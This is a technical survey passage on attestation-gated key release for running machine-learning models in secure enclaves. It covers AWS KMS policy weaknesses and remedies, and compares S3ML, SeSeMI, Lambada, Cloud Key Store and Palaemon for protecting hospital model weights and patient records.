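Trail of Bits found several limits in how KMS handles evidence, and its review gives remedies that the enclave's developer can apply for most of them.

The enclave still needs account credentials in addition to attestation. This is mostly an advantage, because stolen credentials are not enough to decrypt without the approved image, and copying that image to another company's account does not provide the role. Adding PCR3 to the policy also helps keep an attacker from running the approved image on their own machine, where its timing or power use would be easier to study.

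But the credentials come from the parent instance, which is untrusted. With the wrong credentials, an enclave could use a key in another account. Trail of Bits advises developers to build the expected role and the key's full identifier into the image, where PCR0 covers them, and to have the enclave compare both with the role and key in use at run time.

KMS checks an attestation document's freshness only by its timestamp. It accepts documents up to five minutes old, ignores the nonce field, and issues no challenge of its own. A malicious parent instance can therefore resubmit the same document within those five minutes.

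The parent instance can also submit the document with a different request. The document includes the enclave's public key but does not specify which wrapping key or operation the enclave requested. KMS encrypts its replies to the enclave, so the parent instance cannot read them, but the enclave could act on a response to a request it did not make.

The remedy is a TLS connection that starts inside the enclave and accepts only certificates from Amazon's certificate authority, whose own certificate the developer includes in the image. The parent instance can then carry the messages but cannot alter them. Trail of Bits considers the problem basically unsolvable without such a connection. The connection probably ends at ordinary KMS servers rather than at the HSM, so AWS insiders remain a theoretical threat.

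AWS lists only five KMS operations that support attestation: Decrypt, DeriveSharedSecret, GenerateDataKey, GenerateDataKeyPair and GenerateRandom. Encrypt is not among them, so KMS cannot limit encryption under a key to an approved program. This affects the model's integrity more than its secrecy. If the enclave can decrypt a file, that shows the file came from someone with permission to encrypt, who may not have been the hospital. Trail of Bits recommends withdrawing that permission from everyone outside the enclave after the initial setup.

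If the hospital protects several models with one wrapping key, an insider could also replace the current disease model with another, because the files are stored outside the enclave. KMS offers an encryption context, a label set at encryption that the requester must repeat exactly to decrypt. If the hospital labels each data key with its model's name and version, a substituted file fails to decrypt. The label helps only if the enclave's code determines it, since an insider who could choose the label would choose one that matches the substitute.

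ReEncrypt, which moves data from one wrapping key to another without exposing it to the requester, does not support attestation either. Trail of Bits therefore advises designing the system so that it never needs to replace data keys this way. If a wrapping key is compromised, changing it is not enough, because the data keys it protected remain readable. For the hospital, full recovery would require encrypting the weights again under a new data key.

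The review also found vulnerabilities in the C-language kit that AWS supplies for connecting enclaves to KMS. Someone who controls the parent instance could exploit them to attack the enclave. Trail of Bits recommends using other libraries.

### Image hash or signing certificate

The hospital can choose between PCR0 and PCR8, as it can between the exact hash and the signer in SGX. Only PCR0 requires a policy edit for every release.

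AWS recommends using PCR8 together with PCR3, because such a policy keeps working when the image or the parent instance changes. Trail of Bits prefers PCR0, with PCR1 and PCR2 as extra protection, but accepts PCR8 as an alternative. Its argument for PCR8 is that if releases no longer require policy edits, the hospital can give fewer employees permission to make them. But the hospital then has to guard the signing key, which it can also store in KMS.

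PCR8 is weaker than SGX's signer rules in one respect. None of the six registers holds a security version number, so the hospital can't block a leaking build by raising a minimum version. If the hospital has signed both the leaking program and its repaired successor, a PCR8 policy gives the data key to either one. To exclude the old program, the hospital would have to sign with a new certificate and change the policy to match, or add PCR0. Otherwise, it would have to wait for the old certificate to expire, after which AWS's tools will not start the image.

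Some customers combine the registers. Containment Chamber's *AWS Setup for Enclave*, documentation for a small software project, always requires PCR8, adds PCR0 in production, and offers PCR3 as an option. This seems sensible because developers can test freely with signed builds, while the key that protects real secrets is available only to a build that someone has specifically approved. However, someone must be able to edit the production policy.

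### Whoever can edit the policy can remove the gate

The key administrators in the sample policy cannot decrypt anything, but they can replace the policy. AWS warns that this lets them grant themselves and others permissions that the original policy did not include. An administrator could delete the PCR0 condition, add their own role, and decrypt the data key without running an enclave. People who manage a key's tags and aliases may also affect access if the account's rules depend on those tags or aliases.

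For the hospital, this is a familiar internal control problem. It can separate the administrators' role from the roles that run the program, require a second login factor for sensitive changes, and set an alarm on policy edits. The patient's problem is harder, because a patient's device might attest the prediction program and confirm that it is the published code while someone at the hospital uses the account's permissions to get the same keys directly from KMS. The enclave's evidence would still be valid, since the insider never touched the enclave.

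Trail of Bits examines how the developer could convince the patient. The developer could build a hash of the approved policy into the image and publish the policy alongside the code. Before using the key, the enclave would fetch the current policy from KMS and check that its hash matches. This would detect a policy that was wrong from the start, but an administrator could still change the policy right after the check.

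The policy therefore has to be unchangeable, which a customer can achieve by adding a statement that denies everyone permission to replace it. KMS normally rejects such a statement to prevent lockouts, so the customer has to turn that check off.

An unchangeable policy that specifies PCR0 permanently ties the key to one build. If the hospital later finds the line that logs patient records, it cannot remove the leaking program from the policy or add the repaired one. It can keep using the model, because it still has the weights and can encrypt them under a new key with a new policy. But if data exist only under the old key, the flawed program is the only one that can read them. With PCR8, the hospital could still release repairs, but whoever controls the signing key would decide which programs qualify, and the patient would have to trust that person instead of the policy's editor.

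Even this policy can be replaced. AWS's documentation tells customers who have locked themselves out of a key to contact AWS Support, and Trail of Bits concludes that key owners can always have Support restore the default policy, which gives the whole account access to the key without requiring attestation. Trail of Bits does not know how AWS authenticates these requests, and thinks Support probably doesn't check whether an enclave depends on the key.

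This is a reasonable service for a company that has deleted the wrong user, but it means a patient who has verified the code, the policy and the ban on edits still cannot be sure the policy will stay in force. A public, append-only log of policy changes would at least expose a reset, but Trail of Bits knows of no such log for KMS that outsiders can verify.

Azure offers a firmer guarantee against policy changes. Release policies are changeable by default, but a customer can mark one as immutable, and Microsoft's *az keyvault key* states that nobody can change it after that. The vault's reply to a successful request includes the release policy and whether it is immutable, so the program receiving the key can see which policy applied. Microsoft's walkthrough leaves the policy changeable.

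However, the policy covers only exporting the key. Accounts with a separate permission can use the key in the walkthrough to decrypt data inside the vault, so the hospital would have to control those accounts too.

Containment Chamber keeps AWS's editable policies but splits a secret into shares and encrypts them under keys in three AWS accounts, each with its own attestation condition. If different people administer the accounts, an administrator who rewrites one policy gets only one share. The patient would still need to trust that those people are independent of one another, and that AWS, which runs all three accounts, is honest.

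## 2020 to 2024: one gate for model keys and users' request keys

In AWS KMS, the hospital writes the policy for its own wrapping key, and a patient can at most read that policy. But the patient may want a say in which program can decrypt their health record. Two research systems for running models in enclaves let users have one. S3ML (2020) lets a user name the program that may read requests. SeSeMI (2024) has the model's owner and the user each store a list of approved programs, and the key service releases the model key and the request key only if the same entry appears in both lists.

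### S3ML: one key for every copy of the server

A busy prediction service runs many copies of the same program, called replicas, and sends each request to one that is free. If each replica created its own key pair, as in RA-TLS, a patient would have to encrypt a record for one particular replica, and the other replicas could not take over if that one was busy or crashed.

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *S3ML*, solved this by giving every replica the same TLS certificate and private key. They added a separate enclave service, the Attestation-based Enclave Configuration Service (AECS), to create the key and distribute it:

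1. The user attests AECS and sends it the hash of the model server's code.
2. AECS creates a certificate and private key for that hash.
3. Each replica creates a temporary key pair when it starts, and sends AECS the public key with its attestation evidence.
4. AECS checks the evidence, encrypts the service's private key with the temporary public key, and sends it back.
5. The user fetches the certificate from AECS and opens a TLS connection that any replica can answer.

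The user attests only AECS, which attests the replicas, much as the distribution enclave does in S-FaaS. Ma and colleagues give users the source code of everything inside the enclaves, so a user can find out what code the hash represents before sending the hash.

The rest of the system depends on AECS, so it runs as several replicas too. They share a table that pairs each prediction service with its certificate and key. The replicas encrypt this table under a common storage key and keep it on ordinary cloud storage. The first replica generates the storage key, and later ones must pass attestation to receive it. Each replica also seals a copy of the storage key to its own machine, in case a power failure shuts them all down at once. A sealed file opens only on the chip that sealed it, so Ma and colleagues restrict AECS to a few specific machines.

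In tests, S3ML ran on three Alibaba Cloud servers with the first generation of SGX, which reserves only 128 MB of protected memory per machine. The tests therefore used TensorFlow Lite, a framework designed for phones, and four small image classifiers. Inference took between 1.09 and 3.77 times as long as outside an enclave, and communication about four times as long, though responses still arrived within tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Three replicas handled about three times as many requests as one, so sharing the key caused no visible bottleneck.

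S3ML controls which program can read requests but not who may send them, because the table in AECS has no entries for individual users. It also has no model key. S3ML treats only users' inputs and outputs as secret, since the untrusted party includes the service provider, who trained the model and already has it. The hospital, by contrast, distrusts the cloud company and wants to keep the weights from it.

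The software company Edgeless Systems describes a product, MarbleRun, that covers both secrets. An administrator deploys it with a manifest that defines the parts of the service. The model's owner verifies the deployment through MarbleRun and uploads the model key, which MarbleRun passes to the serving program inside its enclave. Clients verify the same deployment before they connect and can refuse to use it, but in this description they do not store any conditions of their own.

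### Attesting an enclave that doesn't exist yet

Hu and colleagues designed SeSeMI for serverless platforms, their term for the function-as-a-service setting of S-FaaS. The hospital's patients use its models irregularly, perhaps when they feel unwell, and a serverless platform charges only for the time a program runs.

As in S-FaaS, a patient may have to encrypt a record before the enclave that will process it has started. Only the platform's proxy tracks where the enclaves are running, so the patient cannot attest one directly.

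SeSeMI uses KeyService, an enclave that runs all the time and has a fixed identity. The hospital and the patient both attest it and deposit their keys there. When the platform starts a prediction enclave, KeyService attests it on their behalf. Excluding the libraries it uses, KeyService adds only 860 lines of code that everyone has to trust.

In the hospital's case, the whole process is:

1. The hospital and each patient attest KeyService, compare its identity with the value they expect, and register.
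2. The hospital generates a model key and each patient generates a request key. They send these to KeyService along with entries that specify which enclave may receive them.
3. The hospital encrypts the disease model, uploads it to cloud storage and deploys the prediction program.
4. A patient encrypts a record with the request key and sends it to the platform, which starts an enclave or picks one that is already running.
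5. The enclave and KeyService attest each other, and the enclave receives both keys if the lists allow it.
6. The enclave decrypts the model and the record, runs the model, and encrypts the answer with the same request key.

All of this runs on a serverless platform with no changes except the settings that give containers access to SGX. Hu and colleagues used Apache OpenWhisk, the open-source platform behind IBM's cloud functions.

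### Four stores and one test

KeyService has four stores:

| Store | What an entry contains | Who adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity keys | A participant's identifier and long-term key | The owner and each user |
| Model keys | A model's identifier and its model key | The owner |
| Model access entries | A model, an enclave identity and a user | The owner |
| Request keys | A model, an enclave identity and a user, with that user's request key | The user |

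A participant's identifier is the SHA-256 hash of their long-term key, which KeyService later uses to check that changes to the lists come from the right person.

The model access entries are the owner's list. The request keys also serve as the user's list, because each is stored under the combination of model, program and user for which it may be released. When an enclave requests keys, KeyService takes the enclave identity $E$ from the attestation evidence and the model $M$ and user $u$ from the request. The release rule is

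$$\text{release } K_M \text{ and } K_R \iff (M, E, u) \in L_{\text{owner}} \ \text{ and } \ (M, E, u) \in L_{\text{user}}$$

where $K_M$ is the model key and $K_R$ is the user's request key. All three parts have to match in both lists, and KeyService never releases one key without the other.

Suppose the hospital has approved one build of the prediction program and granted access to one patient, Ana, but not to another, Ben. Both patients have read that build's code and stored request keys for it. Someone then writes a modified version that saves a copy of each record.

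| User | Program | In the hospital's list? | In the user's list? | Keys released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Approved | Yes | Yes | Model key and Ana's request key |
| Ana | Changed | No | No | None |
| Ben | Approved | No | Yes | None |
| Ben | Changed | No | No | None |
| Ana | Changed, after the hospital adds it to its list | Yes | No | None |

Ben's first row shows the access control that S3ML lacks. The cloud company can start the approved program and pass it Ben's request, but the program gets neither key. In Ana's last row, the hospital itself wants to collect records. It can approve the changed program for its own model, but that program cannot read anything Ana has encrypted until she also adds an entry for it. With an AWS key policy, the hospital could have granted that access without her.

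The processor attests to $E$, but $M$ and $u$ are only what the requesting enclave reports, and the enclave got them from whoever sent the request. An insider at the cloud company could therefore submit a request in Ana's name, and KeyService would release both keys to the approved program. But SeSeMI in effect authenticates Ana through its encryption, AES-GCM, which detects any message made without the right key. The insider does not have Ana's request key, so the program would reject the insider's data.

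The model key is less protected than the request keys in one respect, because all authorized patients' requests use the same model key. Each patient has a separate request key and can use a different one for each model and program, so losing one exposes little. If a flaw in the approved program leaked the model key during Ana's request, the hospital would have to re-encrypt the weights for everyone.

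The double list also takes work to maintain. KeyService compares exact hashes, with no option to approve a signer. A hospital with 1,000 patients and three models needs 3,000 access entries for one build, and patients must store a matching request key for each model they use. A one-line fix changes the build's hash, so the hospital and every patient must add their entries again. A patient's app could do this automatically, but an app that accepts whatever hash the hospital sends loses the protection in Ana's last row.

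### What a patient can learn from the identity

Leaving the weights out of the enclave identity lets one program serve many models and lets patients compute the identity themselves. The hospital keeps its weights secret, so patients would have to trust the hospital's value for any hash that included them. The identity is also the same on every server, so the platform can start the program wherever it has room.

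Encryption protects the weights instead. If someone at the cloud company alters the encrypted file, the enclave detects the change when it decrypts. The model's identifier in the lists is just a label, so the hospital could retrain the disease model, encrypt it under the same model key and upload it, and Ana's entry would still match. This lets the hospital improve a model without asking 1,000 patients to do anything. Ana's record stays just as private, since the code determines what happens to it, but she cannot tell which version of the model produced her prediction.

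The prediction program also verifies KeyService, whose identity it contains as a constant. KeyService cannot contain the prediction program's identity too, because each program's hash would then depend on the other's. Instead, it learns that identity from entries that the hospital and patients send after it has started. Repairing KeyService changes its identity, so the hospital has to rebuild the prediction program to include the new identity. The rebuild changes the prediction program's identity as well, so everyone has to renew their entries. KeyService's small size helps by limiting the amount of code that might need repair.

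### Reusing keys between requests

Starting an enclave, attesting it and fetching keys for every request would make a serverless service very slow. SeMIRT, the part of SeSeMI that runs inside the prediction enclave, therefore keeps as much as it can from one request to the next. Hu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of call:

| Call | What is already in place | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|
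| Cold | Nothing | Start the container and enclave, attest, fetch keys, load and decrypt the model, start the framework, process the request |
| Warm | A running enclave without the right model | Fetch keys if needed, load and decrypt the model, start the framework, process the request |
| Hot | A running enclave with the right model and this user's keys | Process the request |

SeMIRT caches only one pair of keys, for the latest combination of user and model. If Ana sends three requests in a row, the enclave fetches the keys from KeyService once. If Ben (now with the hospital's approval) sends the next one, the enclave fetches his keys and replaces hers, although the decrypted model can stay in memory. Several of Ana's requests may run at the same time in one enclave, each with its own working memory, but they may not run alongside Ben's. This limits what data a flaw or side channel could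 leak from one patient to another.

Caching also means that an enclave doesn't consult KeyService on every request. If the hospital withdrew Ana's access, KeyService would refuse her next key request, but an enclave that already held her keys would still answer her until another user's request displaced them or the platform shut down the container, which in the experiments happened three minutes after the last request. The enclave also keeps its connection to KeyService open after the first attestation, so later key requests rely on evidence from when the connection began. These delays are probably tolerable for a hospital, since a patient who loses access has usually seen the model's predictions already. They matter more if access is withdrawn because of a flaw in the program.

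Hu and colleagues measured the savings on a cluster of 11 machines that support second-generation SGX, each with 12 processor cores and 64 GB of protected memory. Eight machines ran the prediction programs, one ran KeyService, one managed the cluster, and one sent requests. The three models classify images: MobileNet (17 MB), DenseNet (44 MB) and ResNet (170 MB). Each ran on two frameworks, TensorFlow Lite Micro (TFLM), which uses little memory, and Apache TVM, which is optimized for speed.

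For the TVM models, starting the enclave and fetching keys, including attestation, took over 60 percent of a cold call's time, excluding container startup, which is unrelated to the enclave. For MobileNet on TVM, a warm call was up to 11 times faster than a cold one, and a hot call up to 21 times faster. Once the enclave held the model and keys, a request took about as long as it would have outside an enclave.

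The 21-fold figure is for the smallest model, where startup time is large relative to computation time. It was also measured with one enclave at a time. When Hu and colleagues started 16 enclaves of 256 MB together on one machine, each took 4.06 seconds on average to initialize, and generating a quote took about a second instead of less than a tenth of a second. A sudden rush of patients would also make many enclaves start together, because the platform responds by starting new containers.

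Hu and colleagues also compared SeSeMI with two simpler designs under traffic that alternated between 20 and 40 requests per second. One starts a new enclave for every request. The other, modeled on S-FaaS and a similar system called Clemmys, keeps the enclave and keys but reloads the model each time. They wrote their own version of this second design because the code for Clemmys was unavailable and S-FaaS runs only JavaScript functions. The first design was the slowest, and with ResNet on TFLM it made the whole platform unavailable when traffic jumped. DenseNet requests took 0.64 seconds on average with SeSeMI and 3.35 seconds with the reloading design. For ResNet, the averages were 8.28 and 12.54 seconds. Because SeSeMI and the reloading design both reuse keys, most of SeSeMI's advantage over it comes from keeping the model in memory.

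Because the weights are not part of the identity, a running enclave can also switch between the hospital's models, so the platform does not have to start a new enclave for each one. Hu and colleagues wrote a scheduler, FnPacker, that uses this ability. In their simulation, a user tried five models in turn, two of which were already busy with other traffic. When each model had its own deployment, the other three all needed cold starts of more than nine seconds. With FnPacker, only the first of those three did, and the next two responded in about two seconds. The scheduler handles only encrypted requests and model names, so it does not have to run in an enclave.

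These small models run on ordinary processors, but today's language models need GPUs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the encrypted link between a confidential processor and a confidential GPU slows inference by less than 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and hardly at all for one with 70 billion. Those figures don't include startup. Hu and colleagues found that downloading the 170 MB ResNet from cloud storage took about 2.1 seconds, and the 17 MB MobileNet took 0.18 seconds. Loading many gigabytes of weights would take much longer than attestation and key release, so an operator would have even more reason to keep an enclave running.

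### Isolation settings become part of the identity

Even when a shared enclave handles one user at a time, traces of Ana's request might remain in memory when Ben's begins. SeMIRT therefore has optional stricter settings that process requests one at a time, serve only one fixed model, stop caching keys, and clear the framework's working memory after each request, so that the enclave again holds only the loaded model.

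The hospital compiles these settings into the program, so the strict build and the ordinary build have different identities. A patient who wants the strict build can store a request key for that identity only. The hospital then cannot loosen a setting without producing a program that the patient has not listed. An operator's promise to configure the server carefully would be much harder to check.

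The strict settings slow down hot calls, as Hu and colleagues measured for the three models on TVM:

| Model | Ordinary settings | Strict settings | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 65.79 ms | 268.36 ms | 202.57 ms |
| DenseNet | 388.81 ms | 587.79 ms | 198.98 ms |
| ResNet | 982.96 ms | 1265.00 ms | 282.04 ms |

The added time is similar for all three models, at 200 to 280 milliseconds, because each request has to fetch its keys and prepare the framework again. MobileNet's latency rises fourfold, while ResNet, which already takes a second to run, becomes only 29 percent slower. A patient waiting for a diagnosis would barely notice the difference. The operator would be affected more, because an enclave that handles one request at a time cannot share a loaded model among several. In one test under ordinary settings, handling four requests at once in each enclave cut the memory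 used to serve DenseNet by 59 percent.

Hu and colleagues turned the strict settings off for their other experiments, so the throughput and cost figures describe the ordinary settings.

### What the threat model leaves out

Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the operating system and hypervisor, can start any enclave, and can call its functions in any order. They exclude side channels, physical attacks, denial of service and flaws in the enclave's own code.

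Leaving out denial of service is reasonable, since the cloud company can always switch off its machines. Leaving out physical attacks is harder to accept, because the cloud company is the untrusted party and owns the hardware. SeSeMI protects the hospital from an intruder or a dishonest administrator working through software, but offers much less protection from a cloud company willing to open up its own servers. Enclaves in general share this limit.

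Hu and colleagues point out that Intel regularly releases updates for known side-channel problems. They add that many neural-network computations follow the same steps whatever the input, so their timing reveals little about it, and that developers can rewrite those that don't. The timing argument is stronger for the arithmetic inside a network than for the surrounding program, which may, for example, take longer to process a longer record.

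They also exclude attacks through the model's answers. An authorized patient could use the results of many queries to build a copy of the model or reconstruct some of its training data. KeyService cannot prevent this, because the patient is using the keys as the hospital intended, but it does limit such attempts to people the hospital has approved. Hu and colleagues suggest rounding the confidence scores, or adding random noise during training, to reduce what such a person could learn.

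The assumption that the enclave's code has no flaws also covers the inference framework, and *Tyche* (2025) describes a way to avoid trusting that framework. It considers a cloud where the user, the model's owner and the cloud company all distrust one another. The program that runs the language model sits in its own isolated compartment and can communicate only through a second compartment that belongs to the user, so even a malicious program cannot send the user's prompt elsewhere. The model's owner still attests the inner compartment before supplying the encrypted model. SeSeMI has no such outer layer, so a leak in the approved program would expose Ana's record even if KeyService had checked the program carefully.

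### A single service that holds every key

Hu and colleagues released SeSeMI in December 2024 and published it at ICDE, a database conference held in Hong Kong in May 2025. The dblp bibliography lists the paper at pages 2201 to 2214 (*41st ICDE 2025*, 2025). In *Wallet*, Sabanic, Misono and colleagues (2026) still describe protecting sensitive data across short-lived serverless functions as a significant challenge, and they look to confidential virtual machines for a solution.

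KeyService holds the model keys and request keys of everyone who uses it, so a flaw there would be worse than one in any prediction program. Hu and colleagues suggest running several KeyServices, each for different users. This would limit how many patients' keys a breach could expose, but every KeyService that served the disease model would need that model's key.

Poudel, Berthoud and Herwig (2026), in *Lambada*, object to this whole family of designs, from S-FaaS onward, because a central key-distribution enclave is a single point of failure. Their alternative uses proxy re-encryption, which converts a message encrypted for one key into a message for another key without revealing its contents:

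1. Each replica of a function creates its own key pair and publishes the public key with its attestation evidence.
2. The replicas elect a leader. It checks that each of the others has the same measurement as itself, and publishes a re-encryption key for each one.
3. A sender checks the leader's evidence and encrypts a message with the leader's public key.
4. If the platform delivers the message to a different replica, that replica converts it with its re-encryption key and decrypts it with its own private key.

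The leader does for one function what KeyService does for all of them, so a compromised leader exposes only that function's messages. The replicas also replace their keys regularly, for example every day, and erase the old ones a few minutes later. So an attacker who steals a key cannot read messages sent after the next replacement.

Lambada is slower than a design in which all replicas share one ordinary key. In a test of a single function, Lambada's leader took 1.55 times as long to respond. In a voting application that chains four functions, the ratio was about 2.5. It rose to roughly four when Poudel and colleagues also turned on signatures, which prove that a message passed through the functions in the right order, and a log used to detect repeated messages.

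Lambada works better for the patient's requests than for the hospital's model. A request needs its key for a few seconds, but the hospital may store the encrypted weights for years. If the hospital encrypted the weights with a leader's public key, it would have to re-encrypt them each time the replicas replaced their keys, so it would need to keep the model key somewhere else.

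## How the access list is delivered and protected from tampering

In SeSeMI, KeyService releases the key to the disease model whenever both the hospital's list and the user's list allow it, so someone who could write to the hospital's list would not need to break any encryption. The hospital writes its entries in its own office, sends them over a network that the cloud company may control, and relies on a machine that the cloud company owns to store them.

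### From the hospital's office to the enclave

In the design by Hu and colleagues, the hospital and each patient start the same way:

1. They work out KeyService's expected identity, $E_K$, from its code before they connect.
2. Their software opens an RA-TLS connection, checks the attestation evidence in KeyService's certificate, and compares the identity in it with $E_K$. If the two differ, it disconnects.
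3. They send KeyService a long-term key, which KeyService stores under its hash, the sender's identifier.
4. The hospital sends its model keys and list entries, and each patient sends request keys with the conditions for releasing them.

Everything after step 2 depends on where the hospital and patients got $E_K$. If they took it from the cloud company's website, the comparison would be worthless, because the company could publish the hash of an altered KeyService.

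RA-TLS authenticates only KeyService's end of this connection, using attestation evidence. Ana's phone and the hospital's office computer do not run in enclaves, so KeyService recognises them by their long-term keys. Anyone can register a key, and the resulting identifier does not show who registered it. The hospital therefore has to learn Ana's identifier outside SeSeMI, perhaps during a visit. If it recorded the wrong one, KeyService would serve the wrong person without reporting an error.

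### GRANT_ACCESS and ADD_REQ_KEY, line by line

The hospital adds entries to its list with a function called GRANT_ACCESS, and patients add theirs with ADD_REQ_KEY. The two messages are

$$\text{hospital: } o,\ [M \,\|\, E \,\|\, u]_{K_o} \qquad\qquad \text{patient: } u,\ [M \,\|\, E \,\|\, K_R]_{K_u}$$

Here $o$ is the hospital's identifier, $K_o$ and $K_u$ are the long-term keys of the hospital and the patient, and the other symbols mean the same as in the release rule. The brackets mean encryption under the key in the subscript, so only the sender's identifier is outside the encryption. Both messages also travel inside the TLS connection. KeyService processes each one in three lines:

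| Line | GRANT_ACCESS | ADD_REQ_KEY |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the long-term key stored under $o$ | Look up the long-term key stored under $u$ |
| 2 | Decrypt the message with it to get $M$, $E$ and $u$ | Decrypt the message with it to get $M$, $E$ and $K_R$ |
| 3 | Add $(M, E, u)$ to the owner's list | Store $K_R$ under $(M, E, u)$ |

The hospital names the patient inside its encrypted message because it approves other people. Ana's message does not name a user inside the encryption. KeyService files her request key under the identifier whose long-term key decrypted the message, so she can only make entries in her own name.

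Hu and colleagues consider an attacker who tries to add himself to the lists, and call the attack impossible. Suppose Ben tries it before the hospital has approved him. He can register and get an identifier, but a new entry for the disease model has to arrive under the hospital's identifier and decrypt under the hospital's long-term key, which the hospital has sent only to KeyService. Ben can't register his own key under the hospital's identifier, because a different key has a different hash. The cloud company can't edit the list directly either, because the list is in the enclave's memory.

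KeyService must also check that the model in the message belongs to the sender, a step that is only implicit in this argument. Hu and colleagues attach the owner's identifier to each model's identifier, which would allow this check, but the printed algorithm doesn't include it.

"Impossible" also assumes that the long-term key stays secret. A thief who copied the hospital's key, or a dishonest employee with access to it, could approve any program and any user for the hospital's models. Patients' records would stay protected, because Ana's entries need Ana's key. But the hospital could not simply change its key, since a new key means a new identifier and the algorithm has no operation for moving a model from one identifier to another.

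### An encrypted message is not a signature

Hu and colleagues write that KeyService checks that the owner or user has signed each update with their long-term key, but their algorithm shows encryption with the same key on both sides. Read literally, the algorithm makes $K_o$ a secret shared by the hospital and KeyService.

KeyService can still use a shared secret to verify who wrote a message, as long as the encryption includes an integrity check. AES-GCM, which Hu and colleagues use for models and requests, includes one, but they do not name the cipher for list updates. If that cipher lacks the check, KeyService would decrypt a forged message to meaningless bytes, and the decryption would not report an error.

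If the check succeeds, KeyService can attribute the message to the hospital, since only the two of them have $K_o$. As with a MAC, though, the check can't prove this to anyone else. Suppose Ana learns that the hospital's list once included the build that saves copies of records, and the hospital denies approving it. An auditor could not tell from the encrypted message whether the hospital or KeyService had made it. A digital signature would settle the question, which is one advantage of the jointly signed release rules that appeared in 2026.

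The difference hardly matters for secrecy, because an attacker who controlled KeyService would already have the model keys. It does matter in a dispute, where the auditor would have to rely on KeyService's own record of what it received, though attestation makes that more reasonable than relying on an ordinary server's record.

### Why a list that only grows is easy to protect

Knowing who wrote an update, and that nobody altered it on the way, does not settle whether the stored list is current or whether its author can take an entry back:

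| Property | What it would mean for the hospital | SeSeMI's published design |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Only the hospital can add to its list | KeyService checks the long-term key |
| Integrity | Nobody can change an entry in transit | The same check, inside the attested connection |
| Freshness | KeyService uses the newest version of the list | No mechanism described for the lists |
| Withdrawal | The hospital can remove a patient or a program | No operation for it |

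Hu and colleagues write that the prediction program checks the freshness of the data it loads, but their algorithm for that program has no such step. They make no similar claim about KeyService's lists and do not describe how KeyService would save them or recover them after a restart.

Their algorithm has five operations, which register a participant, add a model key, grant access, add a request key, and release keys. None of them removes anything, so the lists can only grow:

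$$L_{\text{old}} \subseteq L_{\text{new}}$$

This makes freshness a much smaller problem. If an operator could roll KeyService back to last month's list, that list would have fewer entries, so KeyService might wrongly deny access but would never wrongly grant it. Replaying an old GRANT_ACCESS message would not matter either, because adding an entry twice has the same effect as adding it once.

The drawback is that the hospital cannot withdraw an approval. If it approves Ben in March and wants to remove him in June, it could encrypt the disease model again under a new identifier and key, then grant access to everyone except Ben. With 1,000 patients, that takes 999 new entries from the hospital and a new request key from each of those patients. But Ben's old entry would still work with any copy of the old encrypted file that the cloud company had kept. The hospital would have the same problem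 removing a program with a newly discovered flaw.

If KeyService did allow removals, someone could restore Ben's access by bringing back the list from May or resending the March message. The cloud company, which may control the network, could also hold back the June message. The hospital would notice that no confirmation had arrived, but Ben would keep his access in the meantime.

### Delegation that expires and leaves a record

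*Keys in the Clouds* (Kurnikov, Mannan and colleagues, 2018) describes a key service that can revoke access and keeps a log. Its Cloud Key Store is an SGX enclave that holds people's personal keys, such as those for signing email, so that they can use them from any device. The owner logs in with a password over an attested connection and can then delegate a key to other users for a limited period, a limited number of uses, or both. The enclave checks that the delegation does not outlast the key's own policy, and adds a section to that policy for each user. These users can't change the policy or delegate the key further. The undelegate command reverses the grant.

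A time limit on access helps against an operator who holds back messages, because access ends even if no message arrives. The limit requires a clock that the operator cannot adjust unnoticed. The enclave uses SGX's trusted time service, which returns the time and a value that changes if someone resets the clock. If that value changes, the enclave stops processing requests.

Before each use of a key, the enclave logs the time, the key, the operation, the input and the output. Because the entry comes first, an operator can't get an unlogged operation by interrupting the enclave, though the log may then include an operation that never happened. An owner who finds a use she doesn't recognise can reset her password and cancel any delegations the intruder made. She doesn't have to replace the key, because it never left the enclave.

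On one desktop computer, the service made about 6,000 signatures per second with an elliptic-curve key. A signature with a 3,072-bit RSA key took 15 milliseconds, compared with 1,282 on a smart card. These figures exclude network delay, which Kurnikov and colleagues put at about 50 milliseconds to the nearest Amazon data centres.

Revocation and logging would be less useful to a model's owner than they are in the Cloud Key Store. There, the enclave that checks the policy also uses the key, so a cancelled delegation takes effect at the next use and the log covers every use. KeyService sends the model key to another enclave, which caches it, so a removal from the access list would take effect late, and a log would record each release of the key but not each prediction.

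Kurnikov and colleagues also propose letting each user decide whether their keys move to a new version of the key service. A repaired enclave cannot open the old one's sealed database, so the user would first approve the new enclave's identity. The old enclave would then attest the new one and transfer that user's keys to it. This keeps a coerced operator from switching everyone to a weaker version, but the keys of users who never respond would stay in the old enclave.

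### Changes that need several approvers

A single credential is enough to change who may use a key: a password in the Cloud Key Store, a long-term key in SeSeMI, or an administrator's login where the cloud policy is editable. Gregor, Ozga and colleagues designed Palaemon (*Trust Management as a Service*, 2020) so that no single person could make such a change. They built it for a company whose machine-learning software ran on a customer's machines, where neither side would trust the other with its code or data.

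Palaemon runs in an SGX enclave and attests programs before giving them secrets. Each security policy lists the exact hashes of the programs that may receive a secret, and can also list the machines they may run on. A policy can have a board of people, organisations or programs that run checks, each with a certificate and the address of an approval service. When someone with the right client certificate asks to create, read, change or delete the policy, Palaemon contacts the board members and proceeds only if enough of them agree.

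Gregor and colleagues set the threshold by assuming that at most $f$ of the $n$ members are dishonest or careless. With

$$f + 1$$

approvals, at least one must come from an honest member. Suppose the hospital's board consists of its security officer, an outside auditor and a patients' representative, and that at most one of them might be corrupt. Two approvals are then enough. An insider who bribed the security officer could not approve a build that saves records unless the auditor or the representative also accepted it.

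The guarantee is limited by the honest member's judgement, because an honest auditor can miss a line of code that logs patient data. Gregor and colleagues suggest that a member could be an organisation that inspects software for its clients, or a program that analyses source code. They also allow vetoes, and say that in practice the parties usually require every member to approve. Unanimity protects better against a bad change, but it lets one absent member block an urgent repair.

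In Palaemon, the board can withdraw a program version by approving the deletion of its hash. A policy can also import approved versions from another policy. If the hospital's program runs on a Python interpreter that another company maintains, the hospital can have its policy accept only interpreter versions on both the company's list and its own. When the company removes a flawed version from its list, the hospital's policy automatically stops accepting it.

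The approval service handled about 210 requests per second before delays rose sharply, and took up to 1.36 seconds to respond between continents. Access lists change rarely, so neither figure is likely to be a problem for a hospital. Reading the code before approving it will take people far longer than the network delay. Attesting a program took about 15 milliseconds, compared with 280 to 295 milliseconds through Intel's attestation service.

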